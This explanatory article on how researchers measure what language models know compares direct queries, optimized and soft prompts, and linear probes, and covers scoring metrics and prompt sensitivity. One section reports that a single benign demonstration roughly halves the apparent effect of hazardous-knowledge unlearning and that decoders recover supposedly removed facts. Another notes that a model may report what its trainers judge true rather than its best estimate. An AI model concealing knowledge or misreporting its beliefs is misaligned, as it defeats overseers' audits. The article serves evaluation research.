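# When Optimized Prompts and Internal Probes Disagree About What a Language Model Knows

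## How a language model's factual knowledge is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on large collections of text, from which it learns many facts. For example, almost any current model will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers can't simply look up which facts a model has learned, because it consists of billions of numerical parameters. They have to infer what it knows from its answers or from the numbers it computes while producing them.

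An *elicitation method* is any procedure that scores whether a model knows a fact. Researchers can ask the model a question, search for the prompt that gets the most correct answers, or train a small classifier (a *probe*) on the model's internal computations. These methods often give different results for the same fact.

A *fact* here is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) brought this format to language models with a test named LAMA. LAMA has a sentence template for each relation, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]", and fills in one end and leaves the other blank. Answers are easy to mark when a relation has exactly one right object. However, *BEAR* (2024), a later test of the same type, points out that a relation like "shares border with" links one subject to many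 objects, so a marker who accepts only one of them will count correct answers as wrong. Triples also leave out know-how, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, which is often what people mean when they worry about hazardous knowledge.

### From a prompt to a probability

Before a language model receives a prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT*, the text "One, two," becomes 3198, 11, 734, 11, where 11 is the comma. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, then gives a probability of 39.71% to token 1115, " three", as the next token.

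Between those two steps, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector, according to Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*. Each layer does two things. Its attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector that was already there, so that, in the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*,

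$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is one token's vector after layer $\ell$. These vectors, one for every token at every layer, are the model's *internal states*.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last token's vector by a large matrix and gets one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, a step that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out along with the rest of the machinery:

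$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 2 for "London". Their exponentials are about 148, 20 and 7, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The difference between two logits is called a *logit margin*. The margin between Paris and Lyon is 2, so Paris is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs again.

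The information behind an answer forms well before the last layer and moves between tokens. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma five worked examples of countries and capitals, followed by "Q: Russia / A:". They then took the internal state at the word "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt and pasted it over the state at "Russia", one layer at a time. Up to layer 21, this changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the model still answered Moscow, because the states at later tokens already contained the necessary information from the country's name. Anyone who wants to read a fact from the internal states therefore has to choose a token and a layer, and a poor choice can miss information that the model uses.

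Results also depend on how the internal states are read. Lombardo and colleagues trained a simple map for each layer that translates internal states into next-token predictions. After the first layer, these maps already ranked the model's final top token first at about 20% of positions. The model's own final readout, applied unchanged to the internal states, almost never ranked that token first until close to the last layer.

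### Three ways to ask about France

The simplest method is a *direct query*. A researcher types "What is the capital of France?" and checks whether the reply contains "Paris", or takes the probability that the model gives to "Paris" as the next token. For an answer of several tokens, the researcher multiplies the probabilities. If the model gives 0.6 to "Buenos" and then 0.9 to "Aires", the whole answer gets 0.54. The researcher can also supply the answer, ask whether it is correct and take the probability of the word "True". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this as one of its scores. A chat window is enough for checking replies, but reading probabilities requires an interface that exposes them. Labelled facts are used only to mark the answers, not to train anything. The method's weakness is that the result can depend on how the prompt is worded. *Give Me the Facts!*,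 a survey by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), collects several results in which rephrasing a prompt without altering its meaning changed the model's prediction.

One response to this sensitivity to wording is to search for the best wording. A search procedure produces an *optimized prompt* by trying many prompts on countries with labelled capitals (Peru and Lima, Kenya and Nairobi) and keeping whatever raises accuracy. The researcher then inserts "France" into the best prompt. The search changes only the input, not the model's parameters, but the input can become very strange. For country of citizenship, a search program named AutoPrompt produced "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing", followed by the blank. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, did not require prompts to consist of words. Their *soft prompt* is a handful of input vectors, which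 they adjusted by gradient descent on 800 labelled facts per relation, with another 200 set aside for development. Such gradient methods need the model's weights. *Evolutionary prompt search*, which keeps a population of text prompts, varies them and selects the best scorers, needs only the scores, so it can work through a commercial interface. The survey lists one related early method, a genetic algorithm that arranges the worked examples in a prompt.

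On BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, Zhong and colleagues raised accuracy over all of LAMA's relations from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.6% with soft prompts. But on the two relations about capitals, the hand-written prompts got 68.0% and the soft prompts got between 49.6% and 60.7%. They suspect that very few prompts bring out capitals reliably and that the search has trouble finding them. An optimized prompt is therefore only the best one the search found, and it may be worse than one a person could write quickly.

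A *linear probe* measures knowledge from the model's internal states rather than its reply. The researcher feeds in "What is the capital of France? Paris", records the vector $h$ at a chosen token and layer, and computes $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. The weights $w$ (2,560 for Gemma) come from training on other questions, each paired with answers labelled right or wrong. If "Paris" scores higher than "Lyon", "Marseille" and the other candidates, the fact counts as known. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 questions and tested it on about 1,700 others. The method requires labelled facts and access to internal states, which means an open model or a cooperative developer.

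Prompts and probes can disagree partly because an open question requires the model to produce "Paris" itself, whereas a probe is given "Paris" as input and only has to distinguish it from wrong answers. The probe's task is easier, just as students find it easier to recognize an answer than to recall it. A fair comparison has to use the same task for both, so Gekhman and colleagues have every method rank the same list of candidate answers.

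### Accuracy, AUC and chance

*Accuracy* is the share of items that a method gets right. It depends on where the method draws the line between yes and no, and that can hide a lot. Take a made-up model that judges six statements, with a logit margin for YES over NO on each:

| Statement | True? | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | 4.1 |
| Lima is the capital of Peru | yes | 3.6 |
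| Canberra is the capital of Australia | yes | 2.2 |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey | no | 2.9 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | no | 1.7 |
| Cusco is the capital of Peru | no | 1.2 |

Every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES all six times and its accuracy is 50%, which is chance. But the true statements mostly have larger margins than the false ones. *AUC* measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Of the nine true-false pairs here, only Canberra and Istanbul are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Moving the threshold from zero to 2.0 would give five correct answers out of six.

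Real models can also seem unable to do a task by one measure and almost perfect at it by another. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The task tests logic rather than recall of facts, but the scoring is the same. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the model answered YES to all of them, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its logit margin had an AUC of 0.89, and a linear probe reached 0.96.

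The score expected by chance depends on the test. Guessing gets 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options. On open questions, it depends on how the answers are distributed. In Zhong and colleagues' data, French was the answer to 60% of the items about people's native language, so a program that always answered "French" would score 60%. For capitals, always giving the most common answer scores 0.2%. On small tests, random guessing can also score well above chance by luck. It gets at least 14 of 20 yes-or-no questions right about 6% of the time.

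Optimized prompts and probes may also simply memorize the labelled facts they learn from. A linear probe with 2,560 weights can normally separate 2,000 vectors without error even if the labels are random. Its score on the training items is therefore not evidence of what the model knows, so researchers report scores on *held-out data*, items not used in training. To test (France, capital, Paris), they have to keep every rewording of that fact, and its inverse, (Paris, capital of, France), out of the training data. Villuri and colleagues went further and held out whole types of problem. Their material had 30 logical structures, and they trained on 29 and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

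### Why disagreement matters

The choice of method is especially important when a developer claims that a model no longer has some hazardous knowledge. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested one unlearning technique with two kinds of direct query. After unlearning, the model complied with 1.5% of hazardous requests, down from 17.9%. When Ronchetti put one demonstration of legitimate science before each request, the model complied with 15.8%, down from 37.4%. The removal looks nearly complete on the first test but only about half complete on the second, and the scores alone don't show why. The training may have stopped the model from answering bare requests while leaving much of the underlying knowledge intact. But the demonstration also raised compliance before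 unlearning, so it may mainly make the model readier to attempt an answer, whether or not the answer is any good.

Facts missing from a model's answers can sometimes be recovered from its internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked models that had undergone unlearning on a set of news articles what year a certain stag party took place. The correct answer was 2005. One model answered 2004, but a decoder they had trained to write out answers from its internal states at layer 28 produced 2005. The decoder could have hit one year by luck, but the same pattern appeared over whole test sets. They also found that two ways of reading internal states can conflict. Earlier work with linear probes had rated one unlearning method well at removing hazardous biology knowledge, but their decoders recovered a good deal of it from the same kind of model.

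An auditor may have the opposite concern, that a model knows more than its outputs show. In three open models, Gekhman and colleagues found that a linear probe ranked answers better than any score they computed from the outputs. The average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who relied on sampled answers would have recorded those facts as unknown, yet they might surface later in a setting that nobody tested.

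Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. They cannot observe introversion or mathematical ability directly, so they infer it from answers to test questions. *Psychometrics* is the study of how to write those questions and check that the scores reflect the intended quality and not something else. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a language model's capabilities must also be inferred, since a benchmark score is only an indicator of the ability that people care about. He expects that combining many imperfect tests will improve the estimate, as errors average out. That holds for errors that are independent of one another, but if every test is multiple-choice, averaging does not remove the format's effect on the scores. Psychometricians have tools for estimating how much of the variation in scores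 comes from the test format (*method variance*) and for checking whether equal scores mean the same thing in different groups (*measurement invariance*). The tools need some adapting for language models, because people have no counterpart to a parameter count. Kearns observes that when researchers applied the standard psychological models to language models' benchmark scores, the resulting "abilities" were largely stand-ins for model size.

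## Stating the claim and scoring direct answers

"The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the rest. It helps to separate four claims:

- *Decodable*: an observer, such as a linear probe, can predict the fact from the model's internal states.
- *Used*: the model's own computation depends on that information, so changing it changes what the model does.
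- *Elicitable*: at least one input makes the model state the fact.
- *Stated*: the model gives the fact when someone asks an ordinary question.

A stated fact is also elicitable, because an ordinary question is one of the inputs that can elicit it. Most other inferences fail. For example, a model may not use the information that a probe can decode, as Villuri and colleagues warn, repeating a point from the older literature on probes. A probe may well be able to decode from the states at "France" that the word has six letters, but the model doesn't need that to answer "Paris". Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. For instance, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state for "Russia" with the one for "Japan", and Gemma answered "Tokyo".

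The elicitable claim must exclude inputs that supply the answer. "Repeat after me: the capital of France is Paris" would make almost any model state the fact, and replacing Paris with Lyon would make it state a falsehood. Anyone can check whether a written prompt contains the answer, but this is much harder to check in a soft prompt, whose vectors come from training on labelled facts.

### Why a probe and a prompt can disagree and both be right

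Let $x$ be the plain question about France and $x'$ an optimized prompt about France. A probe reads the states $h(x)$ that the model computes from $x$, without changing them. The optimized prompt replaces $x$, so the model computes new states $h(x')$ and answers from those.

A probe can therefore succeed where an optimized prompt fails. The middle layers may contain information about Paris after $x$ that the later layers don't turn into a word, and the search may never find an input that fixes this. The reverse can happen if a small model continues a bare question with more questions, as in a list of quiz questions, and never retrieves the capital. If $x'$ contains worked examples for other countries, the model may infer the task and answer "Paris". The fact is then elicitable, even though a probe that finds nothing after $x$ is accurate for that input. To find out whether two results differ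 because the inputs produce different states or because the states were read in different ways, a researcher can also apply the probe to $x'$ and record the model's answer to both inputs.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method. For each fact they consider all paraphrases of the question and all plausible answers, meaning names of the right type of thing, such as cities. Some of these are correct, including variants like "the city of Paris". A scoring method $S$ assigns a number to each question and answer. For one question $q$,

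$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, \tilde a) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of all pairs } (a, \tilde a)}$$

where $a$ is a correct answer and $\tilde a$ an incorrect one. $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over the paraphrases. $K^*$ is 1 if $K$ is exactly 1, so that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and 0 otherwise.

One of their test questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine also called B58. The table shows the scores that four methods gave six candidate answers on Gemma 2 9B. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "correct" when asked to judge the answer.

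| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
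| **K** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. "Volvo" has a higher answer probability than every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" has a higher probability than none of them, so the correct answer ranks higher in three of the eight pairs.

Length normalization takes the $n$th root of the probability of an $n$-token answer, so that long answers don't score lower just because they have more tokens. The scores are consistent with two tokens for "Volvo" and three for "BMW Group". The square root of 0.012 is 0.110 and the cube root of about 0.0015 is 0.114, so BMW Group now scores slightly higher than Volvo, and $K$ falls to 0.25.

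Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" outranks three wrong answers but ties with BMW Group, which counts as a miss. "Volvo" outranks two wrong answers, so P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs correctly. Only the probe ranks all eight correctly.

That perfect score is weak evidence that the probe detects knowledge. The probe's highest score is 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 above "BMW Group". Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, so simple word matching would also give $K = 1$. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the reference answer, but their filter missed this one because the reference answer is "Volvo Buses" and the question contains only "Volvo". The example illustrates the definition, but showing that a probe detects knowledge requires whole test sets with controls for such cues.

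A random ranking gets a $K$ of 0.5 on average, but with two correct and four incorrect answers, it has only a 1/15 chance of being perfect. $K^*$ is fragile, since one mislabelled candidate can flip it.

$K$ resembles AUC, but it only compares answers to the same question, whereas researchers usually compute AUC over a whole dataset. A score that mainly tracks how easy a question is will be high for every candidate on easy questions, where more of the candidates tend to be correct. It can therefore have a good AUC without separating Paris from Lyon.

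*Hidden knowledge* exists, on this definition, when

$$\bar K(\text{one internal score}) > \max_{\text{external scores}} \bar K + \Delta$$

Here $\bar K$ is the average of $K$ over a set of facts, and $\Delta$ is a margin that rules out insignificant differences. External scores can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores can also use its hidden states.

The left side is easier to establish than the right. One good probe is enough for the left, but the right is a maximum over every possible external score, which nobody can compute. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, with a single wording of each question and instructions they had not optimized. The knowledge they found is hidden relative to those three scores, and a better P(True) prompt might bring some of it out. Their definition also leaves out related facts, so a model could count as knowing that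 Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France.

### Other accounts of what a model knows

Villuri and colleagues describe knowledge in terms of *usable information*, a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Standard information theory ignores the difficulty of extracting information. It treats an encrypted message as just as informative as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. By the same logic, a model's internal states can't contain more information about whether a sentence is true than the sentence itself, because the model computes them from the sentence. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear probes:

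$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 p$ that any predictor in the family can reach, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the true label $Y$ given $X$. Replacing $X$ with $\varnothing$ means that the predictor gets no input. Suppose half of a set of statements are true. Without input, the best predictor gives each label a probability of 0.5, for an average of 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives the true label a probability of 0.9 every time, its average is 0.15 bits, so the states contain $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$ bits of usable information. Computation can increase usable information, so a middle layer can have more of it than the input. In these terms, a model knows a label to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the states, and expresses it to the degree that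 the model's answer predicts it.

The main objection is that the result depends on the observer. A large enough observer that had learned geography could label the raw sentence correctly, and its knowledge would be wrongly attributed to the model under study. Limiting the observer to linear probes reduces this problem without removing it. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own states predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's states do. They had a clear advantage only on questions where the models' correctness differed, and even there the advantage was about 5% for factual questions and absent for mathematics. So some of what a probe decodes may be general information about which questions are hard.

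*Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of this measure that subtracts what the observer could already predict from chosen attributes, such as how famous the candidate answer is. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version that scores single items, and these scores can be negative. If the probe in the example gave a true label a probability of only 0.2, that item would score $\log_2(0.2/0.5)$, or −1.3 bits, because a blind guess would have done better.

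*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews philosophical theories of belief as they apply to AI systems. According to one of them, *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to be disposed to behave in suitable ways across many actual and possible circumstances. This is close to the stated and elicitable claims, but it doesn't specify which circumstances count. For example, a model that declines to answer nine wordings of a question and answers the tenth is disposed both to decline and to answer, depending on the wording.

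*Interpretationism* is the view that we should attribute a belief to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this view by giving models 500 cases in each of three areas (kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments) and asking about each case with 16 prompts. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then fitted one number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, and used the answers to some prompts to predict the answers to others. For the most capable models, these predictions put 80% to 95% of cases in the right order, but they were much worse for weaker models. This supports treating any single answer as a noisy measurement of a belief rather than as the belief itself. However, the method uses only outputs, so if training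 had made a model deny a fact consistently across all 16 prompts, a researcher using the method would conclude that the model believed the denial.

According to *representationalism*, a belief is an internal representation that helps produce behaviour in the right way. This roughly combines the claim that a fact is decodable from the model with the claim that the model uses it. The difficulty is that a model may answer reliably about a fact even when researchers can't identify a representation of that fact inside it.

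Stated answers have a different problem. Training can lead a model to report its best estimate, or to give whatever answer its trainers would judge true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem using a weather-reporting system whose trainers have temperature, rain and wind readings but no record of sunshine. The two behaviours look the same as long as the trainers judge correctly, and Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee that the system reports its best estimate. This matters little for capitals, which anyone can look up, but more for facts that the evaluators can't check.

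Knowledge is usually taken to require more than true belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions into tests for language models. The strictest requires the model to believe the fact, everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues concluded that it did not know that platypuses are mammals under the strictest definition. But many biologists would also answer "no" to "Do mammals lay eggs?", because in English such a question is about what mammals generally do. The model passes under a looser definition that tolerates occasional errors among relevant consequences. Testing consequences is useful, but it makes the result depend on the wording of more questions.

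### Asking the question directly

Every comparison with a probe or an optimized prompt needs a baseline of direct queries. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, which looks for the prompt that performs best, from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to test a hypothesis. The baseline should follow prompt science. Someone who tries ten wordings on the test facts and reports the best has in effect optimized the prompt without held-out data. It is better to fix the wordings and formats in advance and report the results for all of them. There are five common formats.

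**Free text.** The researcher asks the question, lets the model reply with the most probable token at each step (*greedy decoding*) and marks the reply. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, accepting only exact matches with the reference answer found just 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because it rejected legitimate variants. A second language model with step-by-step marking instructions found practically all of them, although for one relation about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The researcher therefore needs to check a sample of the marks by hand, especially those for accepted answers.

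Scoring should also separate wrong answers from missing ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this on part of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama-3 8B got 4.0% right and left 57% unanswered, while its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, got 1.0% right and left 95% unanswered. The newer model's lower score may reflect reluctance to answer more than lack of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues told two of the models they tested to try their best to find the answer, which should reduce this problem.

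In **forced-choice scoring**, the researcher offers fixed options, such as YES and NO, and compares only their logits. This rules out missing answers. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, an 8-billion-parameter model gave 1,200 free-text replies, of which 113 contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy was 85% in free text and 94% with forced choice. Forced choice is not always the better measure, though, because the option with the highest logit may differ from the one the model would write. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study in which written answers were less sensitive to the order of the options than logit-based answers were when the two disagreed.

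**Answer probability** is the product of the answer's token probabilities, with or without length normalization. The input has to be formatted exactly as if the model had written the answer itself, including any chat turn markers. Variants such as "NYC" and "New York City" split the probability between them, so it makes sense to add their probabilities. Even answers that the model would almost never produce can be scored this way.

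**P(True)** uses a prompt that contains the question and a proposed answer, with instructions to reply "A" if the answer is correct and "B" if not. The score is the probability of "A" after a softmax over only the logits for "A" and "B". It beat the other external scores in all of Gekhman and colleagues' comparisons. If the model has an equal bias toward the letter A for every candidate, all the scores rise but the ranking and $K$ stay the same. Accuracy at a fixed cutoff does change, so anyone reporting accuracy should also run the prompt with the letters swapped.

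In **repeated sampling**, the researcher draws many replies at random according to the model's probabilities and counts how often each answer appears. If an answer never appears in 1,000 draws, its probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. A single correct answer is only weak evidence that the model knows the fact. A model that names forty different cities as the capital of Chad may include N'Djamena by luck, so the results should also include how often each wrong answer appears.

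### How far scores move with wording

Faghih and colleagues' procedure for making paraphrases is worth copying. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several versions of each question and dropped those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then checked whether each version asked for exactly the same information, and a second, smaller model checked that each version and the original implied each other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the result 92% to 98% of the time. All answers were decoded deterministically, so random sampling did not cause the differences between them.

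Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy mostly differed by less than five points between the original wording and the paraphrases, but results on single questions were much less stable. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording and 38.4% by majority vote over all wordings. The majority mark differed from the original mark on 14% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average. Across the different wordings, 30% of all questions received at least two different marks. Not all of this instability concerns knowledge. Qwen3 1.7B received different marks on 47% of the questions while getting only about 1% right, so most of its changes were presumably between a wrong answer and no answer.

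Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording and the share that it gets right in at least one. The first is a strict test of the stated claim. The second might miss facts that untried wordings would bring out, so it isn't really an upper bound on what the model knows, though they treat it as an approximate one. Lucky guesses can also inflate it. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Before counting a correct answer that appears in only one wording as elicitable knowledge, a researcher should check how often particular wrong answers also appear in only one wording.

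The same caution applies to their attempt to recover such answers. When they had models paraphrase a question before answering it, GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so the gain may come mostly from attempting more questions.

Other studies report far larger effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects several, including a difference of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning and one of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. These figures compare extremes, whereas Faghih and colleagues compare an original wording with an average over careful paraphrases. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and newer models may be more stable. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using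 Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger models and those fine-tuned on example answers were less sensitive. Putting worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. However, a stable average does not show that a model's answer about a particular fact is stable.

### Option order and favourite labels

Multiple-choice questions add another source of error, because models often favour a letter or a position. The first step in correcting this is to ask each question once per rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), so that every option appears once under every letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that two quantities then describe the problem. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the answers to those questions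 fall on the letters, expressed as a standard deviation. Their product is exactly the standard deviation of the letter shares over all answers.

Two models with the same overall letter preferences can differ in how many questions they answer consistently when the options are reordered. In a made-up example, both models choose A 40% of the time and the other three letters 20% each. The first gives a stable answer to 80 of 100 questions and always picks A on the other 20. The second gives a stable answer to only 20 questions and picks A 44% of the time on the other 80.

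To correct for a model's bias toward one letter, the researcher estimates its *label prior*, the average probability it gives each letter over all rotations of the answer options in a small set of questions. The researcher then divides the model's probability for each letter by that letter's prior. Suppose the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others. If the model gives A 0.40 and B 0.35 on some question, the corrected scores are 1.0 for A and 1.75 for B, so the answer changes from A to B.

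A second correction addresses answers that flip when the options are reordered. The researcher asks the question with the options in one order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and chooses the option with the highest product. Ok and colleagues compared these corrections in 41 models and 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, putting every correct answer under the best letter instead of the worst changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. Dividing by the prior reduced this gap to 9.6 or 8.2 points, depending on how they estimated the prior. Reversal reduced it to 8.2, and doing both reduced it to about 5. But reversal raised the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer by 6.2 points and accuracy by only 2.8. A model that answers consistently therefore doesn't necessarily know the answer, so researchers have to report accuracy alongside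 any measure of consistency.

The same correction applies to yes-no questions, where a strong preference for YES can hide a model's ability to rank true statements above false ones, as it did in Villuri and colleagues' smallest model. The researcher averages the logit margin over equal numbers of true and false statements and subtracts that average from each statement's margin. For open questions, the researcher can make a comparable check by asking the question without naming the subject. If a model gives "French" a probability of 60% as the native language of an unnamed person and 62% for a particular person, it has shown almost no knowledge of that person. These baseline estimates can be poor, and Ok and colleagues cite work in which priors from content-free inputs made results worse, so the correction needs testing on other questions.

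Dividing by a prior requires token probabilities, which commercial interfaces often withhold. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that changing the order of the options is then the only workable remedy. Removing the letters and comparing the probabilities of the full answers also requires token probabilities, and it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on one benchmark and 7.0 on another. Tests on easy facts can miss position bias, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few answers left to change. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study of four commercial models in which the bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

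## Optimizing prompts without teaching the model the answers

A direct query can fail because of a small grammatical problem. LAMA's hand-written template for country of citizenship is "[X] is [blank] citizen". BERT gets none of 966 facts right with this template, because the blank needs an adjective such as "Danish" while the answer key lists countries. It gets 41.5% right with "[X] is a citizen of [blank]", a wording from LPAQA, a 2020 method that gathers candidate wordings by mining text and paraphrasing, then keeps those that score best on labelled facts.

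Wording had large effects on other relations too. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, wrote at least five equivalent prompts for each of 32 LAMA relations. For the relation about which languages people speak, the accuracy of BERT's larger version ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% depending on the prompt. Averaged over all relations, the worst prompts got 23.5%, LAMA's own prompts 39.1% and the best prompts 46.7%. The last figure is slightly inflated because the best prompts were chosen using the test facts themselves. Still, writing five prompts per relation and choosing the best one can probably add several percentage points without any search algorithm.

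Search algorithms try far more candidate prompts than a person would. But labelled facts guide the search, and the resulting prompt can encode some information about the answers. A higher score may then reflect information the search added to the prompt rather than information already in the model.

### Learning a prompt by gradient descent

AutoPrompt, also from 2020, builds a prompt out of arbitrary tokens. It starts with a row of placeholders (five in the version discussed here) and repeatedly swaps one for the vocabulary token that, judging by the gradient, should most raise the probability of the correct answers. OptiPrompt, the soft-prompt method of Zhong and colleagues, drops the requirement that the prompt consist of tokens. For each relation it learns a prompt of the form

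$$[X]\;\,v_1\;\,v_2\;\dots\;v_m\;\,[\text{blank}]$$

where [X] is the subject's name and each $v_i$ is a vector of 768 numbers, the same size as BERT's own input vectors for words. Zhong and colleagues used five or ten vectors, or as many as the hand-written template had words. Training goes as follows:

1. Give the vectors starting values, either at random or by copying BERT's vectors for the words of the hand-written template.
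2. Insert 16 training subjects, run BERT on each, and read off the probability of the correct object at the blank.
3. Compute the loss, which is low when those probabilities are high.
4. Work out how a small change to each number in the vectors would change the loss, and move every number slightly in the direction that lowers it. BERT's own parameters stay fixed.
5. Continue until all 800 training facts have gone through ten times, which takes 500 updates.

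The loss for a relation with training facts $D$ is

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D}\log P(\text{blank}=o \mid \text{prompt with subject } s)$$

Suppose a batch contained only Peru and Kenya, and BERT gave Lima a probability of 0.5 and Nairobi 0.1. The loss would be (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or 1.50. An update that raised Nairobi's probability to 0.2 would lower the loss to 1.15.

Under this formula, the improvement doesn't have to come from BERT's knowledge. French is the right answer for 60% of the native-language items, so a prompt that makes BERT give French a probability of 0.6 regardless of the subject achieves a fairly low loss. Five vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers, which is plenty to encode such a preference.

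Recent soft prompts are much larger. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) uses soft prompts to reduce false answers, with 40 vectors for Gemma 3 12B and 128 for Llama 3.1 8B. A soft prompt can also contain training material before the first update. For two of its three models, *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* (2025) takes the 100 starting vectors from the text of a training problem and its worked solution. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, instead starts every vector as the embedding of a space character, so the model initially behaves almost as it would without the prompt. This neutral start is clearly better for measuring knowledge, but it doesn't limit what the vectors learn later.

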